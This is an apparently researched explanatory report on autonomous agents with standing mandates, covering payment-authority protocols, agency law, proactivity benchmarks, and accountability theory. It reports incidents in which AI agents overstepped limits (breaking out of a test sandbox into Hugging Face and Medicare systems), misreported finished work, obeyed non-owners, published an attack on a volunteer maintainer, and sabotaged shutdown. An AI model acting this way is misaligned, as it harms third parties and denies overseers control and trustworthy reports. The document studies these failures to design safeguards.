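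Suppose the owner wants 20 boxes of printer paper for at most $400 by Friday. Before leaving, the owner reviews these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model, and signs two *open* mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, a code that others can use to check the agent's signature, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the seller signs the contents of the basket. The agent then signs *closed* mandates for that basket and presents them with the owner's open ones. The seller checks the basket against the owner's limits, the company supplying the payment credential checks the payment, and either can refuse.

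A language model can choose the paper, but the protocol requires that deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, check the purchase against the owner's limits. If the agent misreads "at most $400" and tries to spend $600, the purchase will be rejected, provided the owner's limit was recorded correctly and the other parties do their checks. But they can check only the limits the owner signed, so if the owner wanted recycled paper and didn't specify it, ordinary paper will pass.

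Another weakness is that a shopping agent could reuse one permission to approve several purchases. AP2 prohibits the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it relies on the agent to follow this rule, even though the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company supplying the payment credential should therefore also track how each mandate is used.

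AP2 is still at an early stage, and its developers are continuing to standardize it in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. In late July, Lumar (2026), a vendor that tracks such standards, listed early adopters by name but no verified production use by a third party. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that today's payment systems assume a person is present at checkout. For now, most owners of always-on agents will have to rely on whatever limits their bank or agent provider offers.

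### How authority goes stale

A valid token shows that somebody once gave permission, but not that the reason for giving it still holds. Suppose the firm hires a cleaning company during a renovation and adds it to the agent's recurring suppliers. The renovation ends in May, but the cleaner keeps sending a $300 bill every month. The token is valid, the supplier is on the list, and the amount is under $500, so every check passes and the agent keeps paying for work the firm no longer needs.

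An expiry date is the simplest protection. AP2 recommends that open mandates last only as long as the agent needs to complete its task. That works for buying printer paper, but keeping suppliers paid is a task with no end. South's white paper notes that long-running work may continue after its first access token expires, so the software has to renew access without giving the agent more than it needs.

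However, automatic renewal weakens expiry as a protection. If the harness exchanges each hour-long token for a new one, a thief can use a stolen token for an hour at most, but the cleaner's payments can continue for years. Before each renewal, a person has to consider what the authority is for, or at least have recently reconsidered the rule that renews it.

OpenClaw added a different protection in its August 2026 release. According to the release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, an automation's connected tools keep only the authority captured when someone created or reauthorized it, and the harness checks that authority against current policy at each run. In effect:

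authority in this run = authority captured at creation or reauthorization ∩ authority allowed now

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must be in both sets. If the owner creates a job in September that can read and pay invoices, then withdraws payment rights in October, the job can no longer pay invoices. If the owner allows the agent to open accounts with new suppliers in November, the September job still can't open them. These jobs can't use tools that need someone present to approve them.

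The detailed description covers new or reauthorized jobs that run on Codex, OpenAI's coding-agent software, so it may not apply to every automation. According to OpenClaw's documentation, older jobs without a recorded cap on their tools keep their earlier execution policy.

The rule stops authority from growing unnoticed but doesn't make it expire. If nobody changes the current policy, the captured and current permissions stay the same, and the cleaner gets paid. OpenClaw is much stricter about the power to manage automations. Its *Manage automations* describes a grant that the agent gets when an administrator asks it to change or remove a job, which works once and expires after 60 seconds.

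Revocation, which means withdrawing permission before it expires, is complicated because the authority exists in several places. Deleting a standing order may leave the scheduled job running, and deleting the job doesn't cancel the bank token. Switching off OpenClaw's scheduler stops its automations and scheduled heartbeats, but the agent can still wake for an event or a manual command. For the bookkeeping agent, the bank token is the first thing to cancel because no job can make a payment through that connection without it, though cancelling it won't bring back money already sent.

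Interruptions can also make an instruction out of date. By default, OpenClaw catches up on recurring jobs it missed while offline. This is helpful for a report, but a payment that made sense on Friday might no longer make sense on Monday, so the agent should check the facts again before it pays.

### Permission over other people's systems

A sponsor can't give an agent rights that the sponsor doesn't have. Within a firm, if the clerk who set up the agent may spend only $200 without approval, entering $500 in the settings doesn't give the agent a valid $500 limit. Agency law has separate tests for whether the agent's act binds the firm to outsiders. The limit on what a sponsor can grant also applies when the agent uses other companies' websites, though the law there is unsettled.

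The leading American case is Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon in a customer's logged-in account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, which barred Perplexity's agents while the case continued.

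An earlier decision seemed to favor Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users shared their passwords with that company. The users' consent wasn't enough because the system belonged to Facebook.

On August 4, 2026, the same appeals court nonetheless lifted the injunction against Perplexity. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions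 for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon and that the assistant was a tool. It distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court in that case had simply assumed that the outside company itself accessed Facebook's servers.

The court ruled for Perplexity at this stage without deciding that a customer can authorize an agent to enter Amazon's store against Amazon's wishes. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the judges didn't address whether Perplexity acted without authorization. The judges also left open claims outside the anti-hacking laws, such as those for wrongful harm. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, notes in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the judges said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through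 its terms of service for users. Courts can enforce such terms. Ropes & Gray recall that the data company hiQ won an anti-hacking ruling against LinkedIn, but was later found in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

The ruling is also preliminary. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but HaystackID reports that the underlying claims continue in the district court.

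Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). An always-on agent that decides overnight to order something has no current direction from the user. If it runs on its provider's computers, it may also reach the website without going through the user's browser. Ropes & Gray expect that a court could decide differently about an agent that contacts a website's servers directly or acts with more autonomy.

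One reasonable argument against letting websites decide everything is that ordinary people could face serious legal exposure if they had to research their permission to visit every service. Goldman raises this worry in the same comments on McCarthy's article, but also asks why the law shouldn't respect a preference that Amazon had stated so clearly. Until courts or legislators settle this, a careful sponsor should treat a website's refusal as a limit on the agent's mandate. For example, OpenClaw's sample social-media program has a rule that the agent must never identify itself as AI in public content. An owner can write that rule, but it doesn't excuse the agent from a website's requirement to identify itself.

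### The bookkeeping mandate, rewritten

The three terms in the bookkeeping agent's original mandate had no end dates, and only the model's reading of the text enforced them.

The version below starts on January 4, 2027. It assumes the agent can pay only through a payment service that applies fixed rules. This service could be part of the bank or a small program in front of it. The supplier list contains the bank details the owner has checked.

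| Limit | What enforces it | Ends | Whom the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only listed suppliers, up to $500 per invoice | The payment service refuses other payees and larger amounts | January 31 | Owner |
| Pay no more than $2,000 a day in total | The payment service refuses further payments that day | January 31 | Owner |
| Pay each invoice once, and hold any that is more than 20% above the supplier's last one | The payment service compares each request with earlier payments | January 31 | Office manager |
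| Never add a supplier or change bank details | The agent's credential gives no write access to the list | March 31 | Owner |
| Use only the invoice mailbox, the accounts and the payment service | Scoped credentials, with no browser or command tool | March 31 | Office manager |
| Report by eight each morning | The scheduler starts the report and alerts the office manager if it fails | March 31 | Office manager |

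The agent can still pay a familiar $300 invoice overnight. For the $700 invoice, it sends a request to the owner's phone with the supplier, the amount and the due date. If the owner approves, the agent gets a credential for that one payment. If the owner hasn't answered by noon, the request expires and the invoice stays unpaid. The office manager can approve the payment instead only if the owner has given them authority to spend that much.

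The owner should still write standing orders telling the agent to ask about anything that looks odd, because the payment service can't detect an invoice for work that nobody did. The agent may then catch some bad payments, and the service limits the damage from those it misses. Under the original terms, 40 false invoices for $450 could have cost the firm $18,000 in one night. The agent can now pay at most $2,000 a day, and only to suppliers the owner has already checked. Somebody still has to read the reports, because the firm could lose $14,000 in a week if nobody does.

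The payment authority ends sooner than the rest because it can do the most harm. Before renewing it, the owner checks whether the firm still needs each of the month's payees, and should take the cleaner off the list then. If the owner forgets to renew it, the agent can't pay anyone from February 1, but it can still read the invoices and report each morning which ones are overdue.

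## How well do agents judge when to act, and what has gone wrong?

The rewritten mandate limits how much the bookkeeping agent can lose in a day, but the agent still has to decide when to act within those limits. Tests of this skill show most clearly that agents step in too early or do too much far more often than they wrongly do nothing.

### Needless help and missed occasions

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 invented scenarios. In each scenario, the model has access to one person's email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet, along with databases and files, and then sees a series of events. The events point to something the person needs, such as a missing prerequisite for a trip, but nobody asks for help. At certain moments the model can look things up, and must then either respond once or do nothing.

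Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of these responses. They accepted doing nothing when restraint was right, and they recorded what was wrong with each response they rejected. The table shows five of the ten models, and each figure is a share of all of that model's responses. A response can be both too early and excessive.

| Model | Acceptable | Too early | Excessive | Wrongly did nothing | Too late |
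|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the ten models, but the annotators still rejected more than a quarter of its responses. They rejected 3,575 responses across all ten models, and 2,188 of those (61%) were too early, excessive or both. In only about 6% of the rejected responses, the model did nothing when it should have helped. Help that came too late or fell short was more common than inaction, but early help outnumbered late help by almost three to one.

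Qwen3.8-27B did nothing in only 3 of its 800 responses, and it was right all three times. The two best models did nothing in about 30% of theirs, but about a quarter of Gemini 3.8 Flash's decisions to do nothing were mistakes. A developer who compared models only on how often they wrongly did nothing would pick Qwen, and its users would get a lot of unwanted help.

Agents seem to do better when they look things up first. In an example from Pei and colleagues, an agent that sees a trip on someone's calendar might check what supplies they need and whether they have authorized any purchases. What it finds could justify a reminder but not a purchase. The proprietary models averaged 2.55 rounds of lookups per response and the open-source models 1.21. Annotators accepted 63% of the proprietary models' responses and 48% of the open-source models'. This is only a correlation, and stronger models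 may simply search more.

These percentages don't apply to an ordinary week. Every scenario contains a real need, and the researchers deliberately included moments when helping would be too early or too late. In ordinary use, an agent that checks an inbox at three in the morning will usually find nothing that needs doing.

When few moments call for an alert, most of the alerts an agent sends can be needless, as *ProactEgoMem* (2026) shows for assistants that watch continuous video from the wearer's point of view. The models caught up to 79.5% of the moments that called for an alert (*recall*), but the share of their alerts that were needed (*precision*) was almost always below 10%. For most models, then, at least nine alerts in ten were needless. When the assistant had to carry out an action over a stretch of video instead of just sending an alert, the highest recall fell to 37.9%.

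Precision can be so low because most of an agent's turns present no occasion to act. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes gets 48 turns a day. Suppose one of those turns presents a real occasion, and the agent catches 80% of real occasions but raises a false alarm on 10% of the other turns. It will then average 0.8 correct alerts and 4.7 false ones a day, a precision of about 15%. For half of its alerts to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to 1.7%. With the values used in Horvitz's formula above, a 15% chance of being right is just enough to justify asking the owner but far too low to justify acting.

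Waking an agent more often therefore has a drawback. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. Adding heartbeat wake-ups mainly made agents check more and catch more, but often raised more false alarms. Giving agents a running to-do list mainly helped them remember their tasks and act more precisely. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to do an immediate task and one it had recorded earlier, but it did only the immediate one. In another failure, the agent could have learned that it needed to act only by checking a source unprompted, and it never did.

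*KnowU-Bench* (2026) found that agents operating a phone sometimes failed to act when they should have and sometimes acted when they shouldn't have. One agent failed to open the weather forecast for a user who checked it every morning. Another assumed without evidence that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and started browsing without asking. The benchmark also has a category for agents that carry on after the user has said no, which is worse than a bad guess because the user's wishes are already clear.

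An agent can also get every task right and still behave badly. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* describes a scenario in which a user connects a language-class app and a calendar to an agent, and tells it to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. The user repeats the instruction two days later. The paper compares good and bad handling of approval with correct task results in both cases, so a test that scored only the results would miss the difference. In the paper's simulation, Proactivity-Gym, Claude Opus 5 had the best average score for task capability, at 65.1, but only 51.7% for temporal allocation, roughly how well it timed its help. Every other model scored below 20% on timing.

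### How long agents run and how often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people actually give their agents, which invented scenarios can't show. It draws on real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on requests that other companies' software sends to Anthropic's models.

In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent started working to when it stopped. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from nearly 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

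Newer users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, although Anthropic cautions that it may not have been stopping at the right moments.

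The Claude Code figures are moderately good news about prompted work, but they provide little evidence about agents with a standing mandate. They come from interactive sessions in which somebody had given the agent a task and could check on it. If the bookkeeping agent acts at two in the morning while the owner and the office manager are asleep, nobody can interrupt it.

The requests from other companies' software come closer to standing initiative. Anthropic had Claude rate a sample of 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Claude rated some of the most autonomous work as low-risk. System checks during heartbeat wake-ups averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages averaged 7.5 and 1.7. Only 0.8% of all the calls, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and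 Anthropic did not report how many of those were mistakes.

The approval figures are also dated. In February, Claude Code asked people to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would take over by default on several plans, and in October the company said it would extend this to most Claude apps. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another route. In Anthropic's own testing it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did, which is believable because people approve things carelessly when they're tired of being asked. But that result doesn't show whether Claude runs commands at sensible times.

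### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and storage, and could use email and the chat service Discord. The agents had unrestricted tool access and could edit the files containing their own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could message it as well. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

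The team published eleven case studies of what went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and used computing resources without limit. They were vulnerable to people posing as an owner, and they passed unsafe practices on to one another. Several reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't.

In one case, an agent tried to delete an email because of a dispute over keeping information confidential. It had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its entire email client, which its owner relied on. It did not properly check that the information was gone, so the secret may not have been protected at all. A competent human assistant would probably have said that the email couldn't be deleted and asked what to do.

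The agents resisted some of the attacks. For example, they refused to help forge the sender of an email and rejected at least one attempt at manipulation. Shapira and colleagues report these failed attacks as well as the successful ones, which makes the study more useful.

The study is better evidence about whom agents obey than about when they choose to act, because people started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw's heartbeats and scheduled jobs let the agents work on their own, but the agents rarely used them and tended to ask for detailed instructions instead, even when one agent had been instructed to act autonomously. This may be partly because heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade partway through the study. But the agents showed no more initiative after the upgrade unless people explicitly told them how.

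### The agent that attacked a volunteer

The same month, an agent harmed someone who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. According to a post that week by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

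Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* also reports that the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that Shambaugh had never said. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs, and Shambaugh guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotes and the chatbot had made some up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes.

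The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, whose account Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator had set up the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, which kept the operator's personal data safe. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator said the agent had acted with little oversight. It kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

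This is the clearest public example of standing initiative going wrong. The agent had a lasting purpose, a rejection prompted it to act, and it apparently published the attack without anyone asking for it. The evidence that nobody asked comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to say so. The operator's precautions all protected the operator. The sandbox did nothing for Shambaugh, who could respond only after the post was public.

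### Agents that exceeded an assigned task

OpenAI's agents caused more serious intrusions in 2026, but they did so while working on tasks OpenAI had given them.

In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents got around a restriction meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported on July 21 that the agents did this to cheat on the test.

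OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents found an unauthorized way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. They rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task but wrongly believed the grading program would demand more, so continuing to attack Hugging Face gained them nothing.

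At least some of the agents noticed the limit before crossing it. In its recorded reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another agent paused because its instructions did not cover an outside company's systems. An agent with no authority over it then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

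The intrusion into an Australian government website happened a month earlier, on June 18. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The health statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of the information the agent tried to get, but the agent got around the refusal and reached files that were not public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

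OpenAI discovered the intrusion on August 11, after 54 days, and told the Australian government on September 10, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox and said it had waited after the discovery to check the facts.

OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", which could also describe the attack on Shambaugh. But the failures need different explanations. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had a general purpose and decided for itself when to act, whereas the agent on the Medicare website had a question to answer and used a method nobody had allowed. An approval gate for unprompted messages might have stopped the blog post, but it would have been irrelevant to the Medicare agent, which never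 had to decide whether there was anything to do.

The boundary is less clear in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Under Ferreira's definitions, behavior that no longer serves any instruction isn't commanded, so this collecting looks proactive and ungoverned. But it wasn't standing initiative, because nobody had given the agents a lasting authorization that they could misuse.

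The same weakness later led OpenAI to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, a month before it was due out. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a problem with "scope authorization": the model pushed ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and at times misreported what it had or hadn't done. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, so an improvement in one version doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

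GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in one respect. It was less prone to stopping before a task is done, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. This is difficult because training that rewards an agent for getting past a broken link can easily teach it to get past a refusal of access too, since both block its goal. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

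### Four kinds of failure

In most of these failures, the agent acted at the wrong time, read its mandate too broadly, obeyed the wrong person, or crossed a clear limit. The bookkeeping agent could fail in each of these ways.

| Failure | For the bookkeeping agent | Observed example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad timing | It pays a bill three weeks early, in a week when cash is short | The early and late responses in HALO |
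| Overbroad reading of the mandate | Told to keep suppliers paid, it emails a supplier to settle a dispute | The blog post about Shambaugh |
| Obeying the wrong person | It acts on a request from someone posing as the owner | Agents obeying non-owners in *Agents of Chaos* |
| Crossing a clear limit | It finds a way to pay a $700 invoice without approval | The Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions |

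An incident can belong in more than one row. The Hugging Face agents crossed clear limits, and at least one of them also had a go-ahead from another agent that had no right to give it. The case of the disabled email client fits no row perfectly, but it is probably closest to an overbroad reading, since the agent treated a duty to protect one email as permission to disable its whole email program.

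Software can stop some of these failures much more easily than others. A payment service can refuse a $700 payment, and a harness can check whether a message came from the owner's account. Neither can easily detect when an agent pays a bill that would be better paid next week, or when an agent meant to contribute to scientific software attacks the people who maintain it. Either mistake may pass every automatic check. A sponsor could rule out the attack by forbidding the agent to publish anything about a named person, but would have to think of that rule in advance.

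Bad timing also differs from the rest because the action itself may be authorized, as with the disputed invoice.

### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

These incidents don't show how often agents fail. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times agents failed and how many times they could have failed, and these incidents are only some of the failures. Nobody knows, for example, how many OpenClaw agents had a proposal rejected that February and moved on. Shapira and colleagues invited people to break their agents, which is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to count them. They point out that a single counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability.

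Some failures are also more likely to become public than others. Shambaugh knew what had happened and had a blog. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only by reviewing its models' past activity, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. News reports therefore probably miss many small oversteps, but they also leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so they could make agents look either safer or more dangerous than they are.

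Cases where an agent should have acted but didn't rarely appear in this record. If the bookkeeping agent overlooks an invoice, the firm pays a late fee and the mistake goes unreported. To estimate how often agents act when they shouldn't or fail to act when they should, someone would have to check every wake-up in a sample of ordinary mandates, including those after which the agent did nothing. OpenClaw's task records wouldn't be enough for this, because they leave out heartbeat turns.

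## Can the agent itself be held accountable?

Holding an agent accountable requires more than getting an answer from it. If the bookkeeping agent pays a false invoice overnight, the owner can ask it the next morning why it did so. The agent will probably answer fluently and may apologize.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on European governance, defines accountability precisely enough to test the agent against. It defines it as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist, so it need not be whoever gave the actor its authority.

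| What accountability requires | How the bookkeeping agent fares |
|---|---|
| An obligation to give an account | The scheduler can make it report, but it has no legal duty to the owner |
| An explanation and justification | It can produce one, which may be false |
| A forum that can ask questions and judge | The owner or an auditor can do both |
| Possible consequences for the actor | The owner can correct it, restrict it or shut it down, but it has no money to pay anyone |

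The agent's explanation is fairly weak evidence. The model writes it after the event, and it may not match how the agent chose the payment. Some agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The owner should therefore check the explanation against the bank's records.

For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from providing information. A morning report that nobody reads or can act on makes no one accountable. Bovens counts fines, bad publicity and a forum's power to block a decision as consequences, so correcting or shutting down an agent might also qualify. Shutting down an agent prevents its next mistake, but may not deter it from making mistakes beforehand. A clerk who could be fired for careless payments has a reason to be careful, while the prospect of a shutdown makes an agent more careful only if it affects what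 the model does. Much of the harm from a shutdown also falls on the owner, who loses a bookkeeper.

### The responsibility gap

If the agent can't answer for the payment, perhaps no person can either. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that learning machines will cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives.
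2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its behavior during use, in response to surroundings its manufacturer never saw. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
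4. Supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine is too fast, has more information than its supervisor, or works where no expert is available.
5. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be responsible for them. In one example, an elevator system that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system would eventually minimize waiting times overall, but couldn't have predicted this wait.

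Matthias was describing machines that keep retraining themselves as they work. The bookkeeping agent's model would more likely stay the same from one invoice to the next. But the agent's inbox, files and stored notes keep changing, and they affect what the model does, so its behavior is still hard to predict. The point about supervision fits even better, since the owner wanted an agent that could work without being watched.

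One reply is that people who choose to deploy an unpredictable system answer for that choice. The owner could have known that the agent would sometimes pay a false invoice, even if not which one or when, and let it make payments anyway. People often answer for risks like this. A driver who speeds through a town and hits a pedestrian is responsible, even though the driver couldn't have known which pedestrian would step into the road.

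Matthias partly anticipates this reply. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings, but Matthias treats that as a separate issue and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. The last point has some force, because someone with no real alternative has made less of a choice. Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, since knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that this one will. This seems much less convincing, because an owner could use a known error rate to decide how much the agent may spend in a day, and would be careless to ignore it.

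The reply closes much of the gap, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or that happen despite sensible limits. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for those harms, but somebody can still pay for them. Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, but also notes that insurance and taxes already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

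### The case for a legal entity

The law could also create something other than a person to hold responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, agree that people should often answer for their agents but think this won't be enough. The person behind an agent may be abroad, dead, unable to pay or impossible to find. Even a careful and solvent owner can't know everything an agent is pursuing, and checking every decision could cost more than the agent is worth. They compare this to a case where a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart may sometimes deserve to be liable, but a law that could hold only Wal-Mart liable would ignore the employee, who was best placed to prevent the killings.

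This comparison works only if penalties can influence agents. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already adjust their plans to obstacles and costs. They expect competent agents to respond the same way to fines and seizures that would interfere with their goals. This is a claim about behavior, so it doesn't require agents to be conscious or to fear anything. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law, argues that liability can't discipline AI models directly because they have no stakes like the money, reputation or freedom that human agents could lose, which are part of why humans behave well.

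The evidence that agents respond to consequences is mixed. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt told them they would never run again. The prospect of a consequence can change what a model does, but in these tests it increased evasion. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going when they had nothing left to gain, so they weren't weighing costs and benefits very well.

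Even if penalties worked, a court would have to identify the right agent to penalize. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets Claude speed up their home internet. Claude creates 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the companies' remaining agents all report that they stayed within the user's settings.

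Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that holding an agent itself accountable would require. *Thin* identity connects each action to a person behind it. *Thick* identity identifies the AI processes that pursue the same goals together, so that a penalty affects only those processes.

They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna then does nothing to deter Betty. Now suppose both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing only one of them won't work, so the law has to treat them as a single agent. Copies of an AI model could resemble the twins in either case, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

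The proposed solution is an *A-corp*, short for "algorithmic corporation", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and it would have to disclose its owners. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key to the company and could issue more limited passes to other agents, such as one for purchases of up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid pass would count as the company's act, so the company couldn't avoid liability by claiming that the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

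A court would then not need to count the copies. Arbel and colleagues expect agents with the same goals to group themselves into A-corps. A manager that gave full control to an agent with different goals could lose the company's money, including what it needs to pay for its computing power. Managers would therefore have a strong reason to share full control only with agents whose goals match theirs, and A-corps that chose badly would go broke. This prediction comes from economic theory, and nobody has tested it on real A-corps. These failures would also hurt anyone the A-corps owed money.

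Suppose the firm puts $5,000 into an A-corp to run its bookkeeping. If the agent falsely tells other businesses that a supplier is a fraud, the supplier can sue the A-corp and collect from the $5,000 the firm put in. Arbel and colleagues also want a public registry where banks and other businesses could check an A-corp's credentials. They think the law should eventually require agents to use an A-corp for actions that affect the public.

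### Shifting the blame to the machine

Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, opposes any form of legal personhood for agents. The bioethicist discusses the attack on Shambaugh and warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people excuse themselves by blaming the agent, much as Air Canada once called its website chatbot a separate legal entity. An agent can produce words of regret, but it can't repair the damage or bear a punishment. The bioethicist therefore wants a publicly named person to remain answerable for each agent.

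The best answer in *How to Count AIs* is that an A-corp would add a party to sue without removing any others. The owners could lose whatever they had put into the A-corp. Courts could also take their personal assets if they had given it too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Anyone who told the agent to do something wrong, or was negligent in creating it, would remain liable. The owners would also have to register, so a working registry would help investigators find them and make it harder for an operator to stay anonymous, as the one behind the attack on Shambaugh did.

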